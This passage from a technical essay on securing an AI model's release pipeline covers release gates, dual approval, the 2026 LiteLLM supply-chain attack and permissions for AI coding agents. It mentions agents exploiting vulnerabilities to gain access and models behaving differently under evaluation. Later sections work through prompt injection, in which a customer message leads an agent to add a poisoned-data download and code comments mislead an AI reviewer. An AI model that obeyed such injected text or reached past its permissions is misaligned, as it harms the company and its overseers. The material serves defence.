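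Suppose an attacker tries to redeploy release 9, which has a known flaw that lets customers extract other people's details. The company reviewed the release's code, tested it and approved it, so all its evidence is genuine. SLSA's list of threats doesn't include this kind of rollback, and a gate based only on SLSA's recommended comparisons would accept the release. A gate can block it only if the company has since raised the minimum allowed release, revoked release 9 or added a test for the flaw. A new test would block it because the old report would no longer match the expected test setup.

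The gate can't stop the poisoned conversations, because every record about them is accurate. Once someone discovers the poisoning, though, the company can use the gate's records to find and revoke every release trained on the affected dataset.

The result of the last attack depends on whose evidence the servers require. If they accept anything the release job has signed, an attacker inside that job can deploy any weights. The TanStack attackers exploited this kind of trust in a genuine release job. If the support company's servers also require evidence from the train job, the evaluate job and Chika, the attacker can't produce it with the release job's identity. The attacker can still block releases or redeploy any version that currently satisfies the whole rule. This protection works only if the release job has no permission to edit the expected values or the cluster's admission settings.

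### Emergency releases and rollback

Suppose the company finds that `v14` is giving customers' addresses to strangers. The safest response may be to turn the chatbot off, which doesn't require putting anything unchecked into production. If the company needs to keep the service running, it can usually return to the previous release, which has already passed the gate.

The minimum release number has to allow this. If the company raised it to 14 as soon as it deployed release 14, the gate would reject release 13 when the company needed it. The company should raise the minimum only when it finds a reason to reject older releases. If releases up to 11 share a security flaw, for example, a minimum of 12 excludes them and leaves 12 and 13 available. The company can block a single bad release by adding it to the revocation list.

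A rollback should restore the old weights, prompt and configuration together, because nobody may have tested the old weights with the new prompt. Whenever the company changes its test questions, it should also rerun the evaluate job on the previous release and have Chika approve the result. Otherwise the gate could block an emergency rollback because the test report is out of date.

Sometimes no earlier release is usable, for instance because they all have the same flaw. Google's products then allow an emergency override called breakglass. Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)* explains that, on its Kubernetes service, a user adds a label to the pod's specification. The system logs every use of the label, even if the image would have passed without it. On Cloud Run, the user has to enter a written justification.

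The Borg procedure adds more oversight by requiring the developer to submit a justification. The system logs it with a reference to a snapshot of the deployed code and notifies Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check continues to look for jobs deployed this way, so an emergency release doesn't become permanent unnoticed.

An override that anyone can use would let an intruder bypass the gate. On Google's Kubernetes service, the override label is part of the request to create a pod, so an intruder who can create pods may be able to add it. The log entry would help investigators, but the intruder's model would already be answering customers. The support company should restrict the label to a separate emergency role and send an alert to someone who can remove the pod. It also has to plan for the check at load time, because the server could refuse the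 weights of an emergency release that the cluster has admitted.

The company can also make its override narrower than Google's. In an emergency it may not have time to run the full tests or wait for Chika, but verifying the digests, the signer and the revocation list takes only seconds. An emergency rule could require only those quick checks and expire after 24 hours. The model would then have to pass the full gate or leave production.

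## Approval by two people, and when it fails

Companies that handle money have long required one employee to enter a large payment and another to approve it. This practice, called separation of duties, divides a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. The support company applies it twice, in Ben's code review and in Chika's approval of each release. However, the gate checks only that Chika is an authorized approver. Chika could therefore edit the system prompt and later approve the release that contains the edit, and Ben would be the only other person to see it.

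### What dual approval assumes

The argument for dual approval has four premises:

1. Two different people have to agree to each release.
2. Their credentials fail independently, so a thief who gets one is no closer to getting the other.
3. The approver sees what will ship.
4. Nobody can switch the rule off alone.

If all four hold, a dishonest employee needs a colleague's agreement, and an outsider has to steal two accounts separately. Like code review, two-person approval doesn't protect against collusion or a flaw that the approver misses.

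Software that compares only accounts can't detect when one person controls two of them. Suppose Ana also controls the service account that updates the company's libraries. She could propose a change from that account and approve it from her own, and the platform would record two approving identities. To prevent this, the company needs a list that links every account to the person who controls it. The gate can then reject a release whose approver also wrote the code or started the training run.

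Chika's approval covers three digests, but a person can't tell from a digest what is being approved, so Chika needs a page that shows which repository and commit the model came from, what has changed since the last release and how the model scored. If the release job supplies that page, an attacker who controls the job can show Chika one model and ship another. The gate should instead build the page from evidence it has already verified.

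The setting that enforces two-person approval is often the weakest point, because an administrator who can switch it off alone can then act without a second person's agreement.

### When one event exposes both accounts

If two accounts each have a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that both are stolen that year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500.

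A single event can expose both accounts, such as a breach of a server that stores both people's tokens. If half of each account's 2% risk comes from such an event, the event has a 1% chance of happening. Two separate thefts add only about 0.01%, so the chance of losing both accounts is about 1%, some 25 times what it would be if the thefts were independent. Once a thief has one of the accounts, the chance that the other is also stolen is about 50%, not 2%.

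Reliability engineers use the same calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup equipment that can fail from a shared cause:

P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the yearly chance of losing one account, and β is the share of that chance that comes from events exposing every approver at once. With p at 2%, the formula and its equivalent for three accounts give these results:

| Share from shared events (β) | Two accounts stolen | Three accounts stolen |
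|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.04% | 0.0008% |
| 1% | 0.06% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.20% |
| 50% | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

Adding a third approver helps a lot if the thefts are independent but very little if half the risk is shared. The support company would gain more by cutting the shared portion from 50% to 10%. For example, it could keep personal tokens out of pipeline jobs and prevent any single help-desk employee from resetting both Ben's and Chika's credentials.

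The 2% is invented, and nobody can measure β well for a particular company. The model is still a reason to look, with any pair of approvers, for a single event that would give a thief both accounts. At LiteLLM in October 2026, that event was the exposure of one key.

### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process after the March compromise. Besides the separate environments and Trusted Publishers, Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists signed container images and a separate repository for releases. An authorized engineer had to start each release, and a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it.

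*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), the company's own investigation, traces the attack to a mistake on May 27, when someone committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to a deployment of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose AI agents proposed changes to code. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the commit and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

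The platform submitted the agents' proposals using a GitHub token from the personal account of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. Nobody had restricted what the token could do. On October 10, more than four months after the leak, an attacker used the master key to enter the platform and copy the token, which gave the attacker an owner's access to every repository. GitHub normally requires people to authenticate again before sensitive changes, but not when a request carries this type of token, which GitHub's command-line tool receives after the user has passed two-factor authentication.

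The attacker used that access to get more tokens the same day. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the attacker began adding commits to throwaway branches of two internal repositories at 22:11 UTC. The commits started workflows that sent an outside address the secrets available to pipeline jobs, including similar tokens for two engineers with maintainer privileges. The attacker deleted the records of both runs minutes later.

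Eleven days later, on October 21, the attacker first tried to change the release repository so that it would build from a different source. The repository tightly restricted who could approve changes, and the attacker couldn't get the proposal merged. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions and pushed the change directly. The pipeline now fetched its code from `Berri-AI/litellm` instead of the genuine repository, `BerriAI/litellm`.

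The last barrier was the approval from the office device, but LiteLLM had relaxed that rule earlier in the week to publish bug fixes more often. After the change, any engineer could trigger a release and any other engineer could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to trigger a release and another to approve it.

Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC and the container registries seven minutes later. At 11:53 the attacker began deleting the run records. A researcher at Upwind, a security company, reported the attack at 12:06, and LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, and LiteLLM had removed the container images by 14:20. Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads, according to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*.

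The release stole credentials for cloud services, code repositories and AI providers. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* reports that the attacker began testing stolen AWS credentials about four and a half hours after taking them, partly to see which AI models the credentials gave access to.

Help Net Security also repeats LiteLLM's first theory of the theft, that the attacker had found the tokens in an internal system's logs. Jensen and Wang replaced that theory two days later with the explanation involving the unrevoked key. They don't specify which account triggered the release. According to the earlier report, one account changed the pipeline and triggered the release, another approved it and a third deleted the records.

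### Which checks would have stopped it

Every premise of the argument for dual approval had failed by the time the release went out:

| Step | Premise that failed | Check that could have blocked the step |
|---|---|---|
| The master key stays valid after the leak | none yet; this was the way in | revoking the key and testing that it no longer works |
| The attacker copies the owner's token | nobody can switch the rule off alone | a service account that can only propose changes, in chosen repositories |
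| Workflows reveal two engineers' tokens | credentials fail independently | no personal tokens among the pipeline's secrets |
| The owner's token removes the restrictions on the release repository | nobody can switch the rule off alone | a second person's approval for changes to the rule |
| The pipeline builds from a lookalike repository | the approver sees what will ship | an automatic comparison of the source with the expected name |
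| Two stolen tokens trigger and approve the release | two different people agree | approval from a physical device |

Revoking the key in May would have been the easiest remedy and would have closed the attacker's route. Even with the key still valid, a restricted token would have limited the damage, because the attacker could have proposed changes but couldn't have altered the release repository's settings.

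The device in the office would have helped less than it seems because, as Jensen and Wang acknowledge, an attacker with an owner's token could have relaxed or removed the requirement anyway. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to keep conspicuous entries out of the audit logs. If the rule had been in force that week, the attacker would have had to make one more visible change to the settings, which might have alerted someone but wouldn't have blocked the release.

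The restricted approvals on the release repository worked until the attacker removed them. Even with three stolen accounts, the attacker couldn't get a change merged through the normal process. The approvals failed because the owner's account could override a rule meant to apply to everyone.

Comparing source repositories is the most useful check for LiteLLM's users, because an attacker who controls LiteLLM's GitHub account can't disable it on a customer's servers. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed `Berri-AI/litellm` as the source, which has one more hyphen than the official name. An engineer could miss the hyphen, but a program that compares the names exactly would catch it. Inspecting the official source code would have revealed nothing, because the code tagged as version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*.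 Checking the signature would not have helped either, because the release pipeline signed the malicious version.

A company can protect its approval rule by requiring several people to approve changes to the rule as well as the actions it covers. Lit Protocol, a system for managing cryptographic keys, keeps a list of the programs that may receive keys, and a quorum of signers has to agree to any change, so a thief with one signer's key can't add a program. But an approved change takes effect at once, so nobody has time to object if a thief gets enough keys for a quorum. A mandatory one-day delay would give the other signers a chance to notice.

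The support company could do something similar for its list of approvers and its expected values. It would have to keep both outside the GitHub organization that holds the code, because otherwise an organization owner could rewrite them along with the code.

### What LiteLLM changed

LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account that it was confident the attacker hadn't reached. Jensen and Wang report that LiteLLM assumed the attacker had all of the company's tokens and keys, and that it was revoking them all, including those for outside vendors.

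LiteLLM also changed how it signs container images, according to its *Docker Image Security Guide*. It replaced its signing key on October 23 and stopped using a stored key on November 15. The release workflow now signs images through Sigstore, and the guide tells users to accept only images signed by that workflow, running from the `main` branch of LiteLLM's release repository.

This removes a secret that a thief could copy, but it probably wouldn't have stopped the October release. The attacker changed the genuine release repository and then ran its pipeline. If the change was on `main`, Sigstore would have issued a certificate with the identity users now expect, even though the workflow had fetched its code from elsewhere. A user would still have needed to check the source in the build record.

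The new method makes recovery easier because there is no stored key to replace. After the October attack, users had to learn which of two keys belonged to which release, and LiteLLM warned them to trust the old key only on images published before version 1.107.0. However, the change inconveniences some users, because Google Cloud's Binary Authorization checks signatures against a fixed public key and can't verify the new ones.

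Finding tokens like the owner's before an attacker does is a separate task. In September 2026 GitHub began letting enterprise customers export an inventory of the keys and tokens that can reach their code. Smith (2026), in *GitHub Gives Enterprises a Full Count of Who Holds the Keys*, suggests exporting the list regularly to find unused tokens, broad permissions and credentials with no expiry date. A security team reading it might have asked why an experimental system needed an owner's token. The inventory doesn't enforce anything, so someone has to act on what they find in it.

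### Approvals that need a physical device

Hardware security keys make it harder to steal two approvers' credentials in one breach. IT Brew's *Why (and how) T-Mobile got 200,000 YubiKeys going* describes one common type, which stores a private key. When its owner plugs it in and taps it, the device signs a challenge from the website or application. An attacker can't trick the owner into revealing a password, because the owner never types one, and a breach of a server exposes no private keys.

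T-Mobile, a phone company, began giving employees about 200,000 of these devices in late 2023. Mark Clancy, a senior security executive who helped run the programme, told IT Brew that the company went from many compromises of employees' identities to none for hundreds of days in a row. T-Mobile also centralized its sign-in system during the rollout, so the devices may not account for the whole improvement.

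Hardware keys protect sign-in, but the LiteLLM attacker never had to sign in because the stolen tokens came from sessions in which the real users had already proved who they were. T-Mobile's approach therefore wouldn't have stopped the October attack unless the approval step itself had required a hardware key.

At the support company, Chika's device could sign the three digests of each release. A thief with a token from Chika's laptop could read the approval page but couldn't approve anything. Most of these devices have no screen, so malware on the laptop could still show Chika one release while sending the device the digests of another. Chika could guard against that by comparing the digests on a second machine before tapping.

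### Employees who act alone

Hardware keys do not stop an employee from misusing their own account. Two incidents at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, show how much one person may be able to change.

In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said publicly that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI removed it.

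In May 2025 Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said publicly that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, bypassing the company's review process. The company promised further checks so that employees couldn't edit the prompt without review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

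According to Babuschkin, no second person had agreed to the February change. In May, xAI had a review rule, but someone got around it. xAI didn't explain how, so outsiders can't tell whether the person used administrator rights, an emergency procedure or a route the rule never covered. If the production servers had accepted only prompts with an approved digest, as the support company's do, avoiding the code review wouldn't have been enough to change Grok's answers.

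ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of models for a research project. It said its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and it rejected online claims that the sabotage had involved 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars. Reuters reported the following month that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

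Approval before release comes too late for that kind of sabotage, because the harm ByteDance alleged was to the training work itself. A company would need to require review of any code that runs in a shared training job and stop one user's programs from altering another's. Logs of who changed what would also help, since failed training runs are common and staff may spend weeks looking for an accidental bug.

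With insiders, the independence of two approvals depends more on the reviewers' judgement than on their credentials. Ben may approve Ana's changes quickly after two years of finding nothing wrong with them, and an intern may not feel able to reject a manager's request. The beta-factor calculation applies here too, with a shared habit or boss in place of a shared server. A company can reduce this risk by choosing reviewers at random or from another team, though reviewers from another team may understand less of the code.

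### Dual control at frontier developers

The companies that train the most capable models have published several commitments to dual control, mostly in documents about keeping weights secret. OpenAI said in a 2024 description of its research infrastructure that access to storage containing model weights required approval from more than one person. In May 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4, along with limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

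These measures follow the concern of an influential report from RAND, a US research organization. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues define five security levels by the attackers that each should usually defeat:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
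| 4 | leading state-level hacking organizations in their standard operations |
| 5 | the most capable of those organizations in their top-priority operations |

Approval by two people becomes particularly important at level 3, where the attacker may already work for the company. Google DeepMind uses these levels in its security recommendations. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams.

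The levels measure protection against the theft of weights, and some of the same controls do little against tampering. For example, if the support company's servers could send out only 1 MB of data per second, copying the 16 GB model would take about four and a half hours, during which someone might notice. But an attacker who wants to poison the model doesn't need to take anything out, and the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor would pass through an incoming connection almost at once.

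Permission to read and permission to write also need separate rules. A company that required two people to approve every download of its weights, but let any engineer edit the training data without a second person's approval, would have good protection against theft but poor protection against sabotage.

Some commitments do cover changes. OpenAI also said in its description that merging code into the branch that deploys its research infrastructure required approval from several people. Anthropic had argued in 2023 for two-party control over the systems used to develop and deploy frontier models, which would include training code. Outsiders can't check from either document how often administrators override the rule, and the LiteLLM attack depended on such an override.

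### The cost in speed

LiteLLM loosened its approval rule to release more often. The old rule required one device in one office for every release, which is safe but slow. IT-Administrator reports that the change was meant to let two engineers deliver bug fixes to customers daily.

Most of the time an approval takes is spent waiting. Suppose the support company makes 20 releases a month, and Chika takes three hours to get to each request but only 15 minutes to review it. Approval then adds 60 hours of delay and five hours of work a month. A second authorized approver could remove much of the delay without weakening the rule, if that person meets the same conditions as Chika and has their own hardware key.

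Letting any two engineers approve is a much larger change. With two designated accounts and independent thefts, the yearly chance of losing both was 0.04%. If any two of ten engineers can approve, the chance that a thief gets two accounts rises to about 1.6%, even though each account is as secure as before. Shared exposure would raise it further. LiteLLM could instead have enrolled a few more devices, which would have spared its engineers the trip to the office while still requiring more than tokens.

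Restricting access can also slow the response to an attack. LiteLLM removed its malicious container images almost an hour after PyPI had frozen the package, partly because it had to wake the few people with access to the registry. Companies can avoid this by requiring two people to publish a release but only one to withdraw it. A thief with one stolen account could then take the chatbot offline, but that is usually less harmful than replacing the model.

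Users can also trade speed for safety. The Upwind researcher reported the malicious release 27 minutes after it appeared, and PyPI quarantined it within two hours. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided it, but would also receive urgent security fixes a day late. It could exempt fixes for flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and require a second person to approve each exemption.

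## AI agents that write code and run pipeline jobs

When Ben reviews a change to the training code, it may have been written by an AI agent rather than by Ana. An AI agent is a program that sends a language model a task, then repeatedly runs the commands the model outputs and returns the results to it until the task is finished. Such agents now write much of the code at AI companies.

In April 2026, Google said that AI generated about 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and that engineers review that code (Jacobs, *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*). In May, Anthropic's chief financial officer put the company's share at "90%-plus" (Thubron, *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*). In June, Ghosh (2026) put Anthropic's share at more than 80% of new production code in *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic*.

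These numbers are hard to compare because, as Thubron notes, some companies count new code and others count shipped code or any work done with AI help. They can also overstate the company-wide average. Anthropic's chief executive earlier claimed 90%, but Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share across the company at about half, because the higher figure applied only to some teams. Agents also do more than write code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the company's own estimate from September. None of these figures measures how much code a person read before it ran.

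An agent is a principal and needs permissions like any other, but its behaviour is harder to predict because it chooses each step as it goes, partly based on text it has just read. The train job, by comparison, runs the same reviewed script every time.

### Whose name goes in the log

Suppose Ana asks a coding agent to make the train job load its data faster. The agent edits `train.py` on a new branch and proposes the change. It needs access to the source code store to do this, and the company can provide that access in three ways.

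The quickest way to give an agent access is for Ana to lend it a personal GitHub token. The log then records the agent's edits as Ana's. The agent also gets all of the token's access, which may include other repositories, the train workflow and the ability to approve colleagues' proposals. If Ben also lends a token to an agent, one agent could write a change and the other could approve it. The log would show that Ana and Ben had agreed to the change, although neither had read the code. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that lending credentials to agents has quickly become common and leaves nobody clearly accountable. Running an agent under a person's account on a laptop has much the same effect.

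The company can instead give the agent its own identity, such as `spiffe://support.example/code-agent`, and let it write only to branches whose names start with `agent/`. The log then separates the agent's edits from Ana's, and an administrator can cut off the agent without locking Ana out. However, the log doesn't show who asked for each edit, and anyone who can send the agent a message can use its permissions. Ana could also ask the agent for a change and then approve it, as with any service account Ana controls. This arrangement suits an agent that works for nobody in particular, such as one that checks for library updates every night.

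Under the remaining arrangement, the agent acts for Ana with a token that records both of them. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, describe how to do this with OAuth 2.0, the standard behind web pages that ask whether an app may access your account. They wrote the document as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The agent gets its token in four steps:

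1. The agent directs Ana to the company's authorization server, the service that issues access tokens.
2. Ana signs in there and approves the access that the agent has requested.
3. The server sends the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity, for instance with its SPIFFE credentials, and exchanges the code for an access token.

Ana's password never reaches the agent. The token might contain these claims:

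| Claim | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `client_id` | `spiffe://support.example/code-agent` | the agent |
| `sub` | `ana` | the person it acts for |
| `aud` | source code store | the service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | write to `agent/` branches | what the token allows |
| `exp` | 15 minutes after issue | expiry time |

In GitHub's pipeline tokens, `sub` identifies a repository and branch, but here it identifies a person. The source code store can check both identities and allow only what all three sets of rules permit:

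allowed = agent's permissions ∩ Ana's permissions ∩ token's scope

If a trainee with no access to the training code asks the agent to edit it, the store denies the agent access because `sub` now identifies the trainee.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What the agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's token | `ana` edited `train.py` | everything Ana's token opens |
| Agent's own identity | `code-agent` edited `train.py` | everything the agent's account opens, whoever asks |
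| Delegated token | `code-agent`, acting for `ana`, edited `train.py` | only what the agent, Ana and the token's scope all allow |

The delegated token also lets the release gate detect that Ana's approval would not add a second person, so the gate can wait for Ben's.

Kasselman and colleagues require a log entry to include the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related requests. Even that record can lose detail when an agent starts other agents to handle parts of a task. According to minutes from the IETF's July 2026 meeting, a presenter explained that these sub-agents use the credentials of the agent that started them, so every request appears to come from that agent. Another participant replied that existing OAuth methods could prevent this sharing of credentials.

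### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is led to misuse its authority by someone who lacks that authority. The trainee who asks the agent to edit the training code is trying to make it a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, gives a similar example. An agent that installs security updates has write access to the whole file system. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, destroying evidence that the employee's own account had no permission to change.

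When an agent uses a delegated token to act for an employee, a server that checks the employee's permissions will block a request the employee isn't allowed to make. Delegated tokens give much less protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read while it works for someone else.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives everything as text and has no reliable way to separate Ana's instructions from material she wanted it to examine. At each step of its loop, the agent sends the model its standing instructions, Ana's request, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.

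The agent might open raw customer conversations to find out why they load slowly. In one, a customer has written that the maintenance agent must also fetch a file from a certain address. The file contains poisoned examples. If the model treats the sentence as part of its task, the agent adds a line to `train.py` that downloads the file.

The customer has no account at the company, yet every access check passes because Ana and the agent are both allowed to edit the training code and the token's scope includes the branch. The log entry correctly shows that the agent used Ana's authority, but Ana never asked for the download. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that such entries look legitimate and delay detection. Attackers have already used agents against their owners, as in the 2025 Nx attack.

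The agent has also opened a new transfer path, in MITRE's sense, from customers to the source code, which controls all four jobs.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

NIST considers safeguards inside the model insufficient for now, so the company should plan for some injected instructions to succeed. The best protection is to deny publishing and other important write permissions to any job that reads outside text. TanStack's misconfigured workflow violated this rule.

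The support company could use one agent to read conversations and another to edit code. The reading agent would have no write access to the source code store. If it passed a free-text summary to the coding agent, the summary could contain an injected instruction. The reading agent should instead return values from a fixed list, such as a file number and one of ten possible causes of slow loading.

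A version of MITRE's low-water mark policy would also work. The company would revoke the agent's write token as soon as the agent opened a raw conversation. Losing the token would disrupt an agent less than it would disrupt a long training run, because an agent can hand over its findings and start a new session in seconds.

Outside text is hard to avoid completely because it includes library documentation, web search results, error messages and comments in downloaded code. Some organizations at the September 2025 summit described by Rahman and colleagues block or tightly limit connectors that give agents access to internal systems. Blocking everything would make a coding agent much less useful, so most companies will accept some exposure and need to limit the damage.

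Narrow, short-lived tokens limit the damage a coding agent can do. Kasselman and colleagues say the language model should never be given credentials. Instead, the program around the model adds the token to each request, so injected text can't make the model reveal it. Injected text can still cause a request, so the agent's token should not allow it to merge changes, alter repository settings or start the release job. A broad token is dangerous even if the agent behaves well, because it can be stolen. In October 2026, an attacker took an organization owner's token from LiteLLM's agent platform.

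Servers should also check permissions at every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes systems that check only when the agent starts and keep relying on the result after circumstances change. Kasselman and colleagues recommend transaction tokens for calls between the parts of a service, because each token covers one operation with specific details. The support company could apply this to training with a token that permits one run from commit `8ac1…` on dataset `91c4…`, so a misled agent couldn't use it to train on anything else.

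An agent may look for ways around these limits. NIST warns that agents can exploit vulnerabilities or use forgotten credentials to gain more access. The company should run the agent in a container that holds no other secrets and can reach only the services the task requires.

A person should approve the exact commit before the change merges. If the agent displays a message that it has adjusted the loader, and Ben clicks "yes" in the agent's own window, the agent controls both the description of the change and the record of Ben's answer. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept such a click as authorization. The authorization server has to obtain the answer itself, for example through a notification on Ben's phone. That request should include the commit's digest, and Ben should read the changes on the code platform, not rely on the agent's summary. If the agent edits the code afterwards, the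 digest changes and Ben has to approve again.

Frequent permission requests from an agent can defeat human approval checks, because people may start clicking "allow" without reading. NIST compares these requests to attacks in which a thief floods someone with sign-in prompts until the person accepts one. Asking for approval once per finished proposal is safer than asking for every command.

### Whether an agent can be one of two approvers

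If only Ana and an AI reviewer approve a change, it doesn't meet level 4 of SLSA's Source Track. That level requires two trusted people, and the AI reviewer is a principal but not a person. A company could still write a looser rule of its own.

The main argument for using an AI reviewer is scale. If agents raise the number of proposals from three a day to 30, Ben will either hold up the work or stop reading carefully. An AI reviewer can read every line of all 30 and apply the same checks to each. It also won't approve a change because the author is a friend or a manager.

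However, two agents may fail together. If the same model writes and reviews the code, a flaw that it doesn't recognize will pass both times. This is the shared-cause problem from the beta-factor model. A reviewer built on another company's model would probably share fewer of the writer's weaknesses, but the same comment could still mislead both agents.

The reviewer also has to read text written by the attacker, who can add a code comment that addresses the reviewer directly or says that the security team has already checked the next function. If the reviewer is a publicly available model, the attacker can test different versions on a private copy, which isn't possible with Ben. The model's consistency then helps the attacker, because a version that passes in private will probably pass the real review too. If each version had an independent 10% chance of passing, 20 attempts would give the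 attacker an 88% chance of finding one that passed.

Another weakness is that anyone who can edit the reviewer's instructions can control whether it approves a change. If Ana maintains the reviewer, a change that she proposes and it approves may depend on her decision alone.

The auditing test by Treutlein and colleagues offers some indirect support for AI reviewers, but it involved auditing models rather than code changes, and a person worked with the agent. Participants in Rahman and colleagues' summit worried that relying on AI output weakens review, though they based this on experience and opinion rather than measurements. The Australian Signals Directorate says agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so an AI reviewer's test results may not predict its everyday performance.

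The company could gather more direct evidence by planting 100 harmful changes and recording which ones each reviewer misses. Suppose Ben misses 20 and the agent misses 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, about two changes will get past both. If nine get past both, Ben catches only one of the 10 that the agent missed. The company should then repeat the test with testers who can revise each rejected change and try again, because a real attacker would do the same.

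Unless both tests give good results, the company should let the AI reviewer block a change but not count its approval towards the required two, because a mistaken approval can put harmful code into the train job, while a mistaken refusal just delays the change. The list that links accounts to people should also link each agent to the person it acts for and to whoever controls its instructions.

### Proposed standards for agent identity

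NIST has not yet issued guidelines on agent identity that the support company could adopt. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*, on February 5 and invited comments until April 2. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference talk on November 10.

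The listing describes a planned project to demonstrate how agents can prove their identity and obtain permissions. But according to the project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE, NIST's cybersecurity centre, has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback on the project's scope and on whether a demonstration would be the best result. In *Back to the Future*, NIST staff already call for agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates them, and recommend building on OAuth and SPIFFE.

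The IETF's work is more detailed. Its workload identity working group, WIMSE, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and continues it under a new name. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the document, not that it has approved the contents. The draft explains how to combine existing protocols and introduces no new ones. Its contributors include employees of AWS, OpenAI and Okta, which sells identity software.

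Several people supported the work at the July meeting, but the IETF minutes also record an objection that it conflates definitions and a request to separate agents from workloads. The distinction matters because a workload identity shows which program is running, while an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, its instructions and what it has read. If someone rewrites the coding agent's instructions, its SPIFFE ID can stay the same. An official who oversees the group supported the work at a June meeting but wanted the group to finish existing projects before adding more, according to IETF (2026) minutes.

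A separate proposal in May 2026 called for an IETF group on tracing agents' actions and the authority behind them. In a reply on the mailing list, Sweeney (2026) asked for guidance on chains in which one step uses a cookie or an API key instead of OAuth. The support company would face this problem if its coding agent called an older tool that accepts only a shared key, because the tool's log would show the key but not link the call to Ana.

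Participants at the September 2025 summit also discussed treating agents as first-class identities, which means giving each agent its own identity instead of a borrowed one. Rahman and colleagues report two related ideas. One is to define who owns an agent-run workflow. The other is to limit high-impact actions, such as changing code, to agents used by experienced developers, while junior engineers' agents would have read-only access. That limit might prevent some beginners' mistakes, but a stranger's text can mislead a senior engineer's agent as easily as a junior engineer's, and the senior engineer's agent would have permission to change the code.
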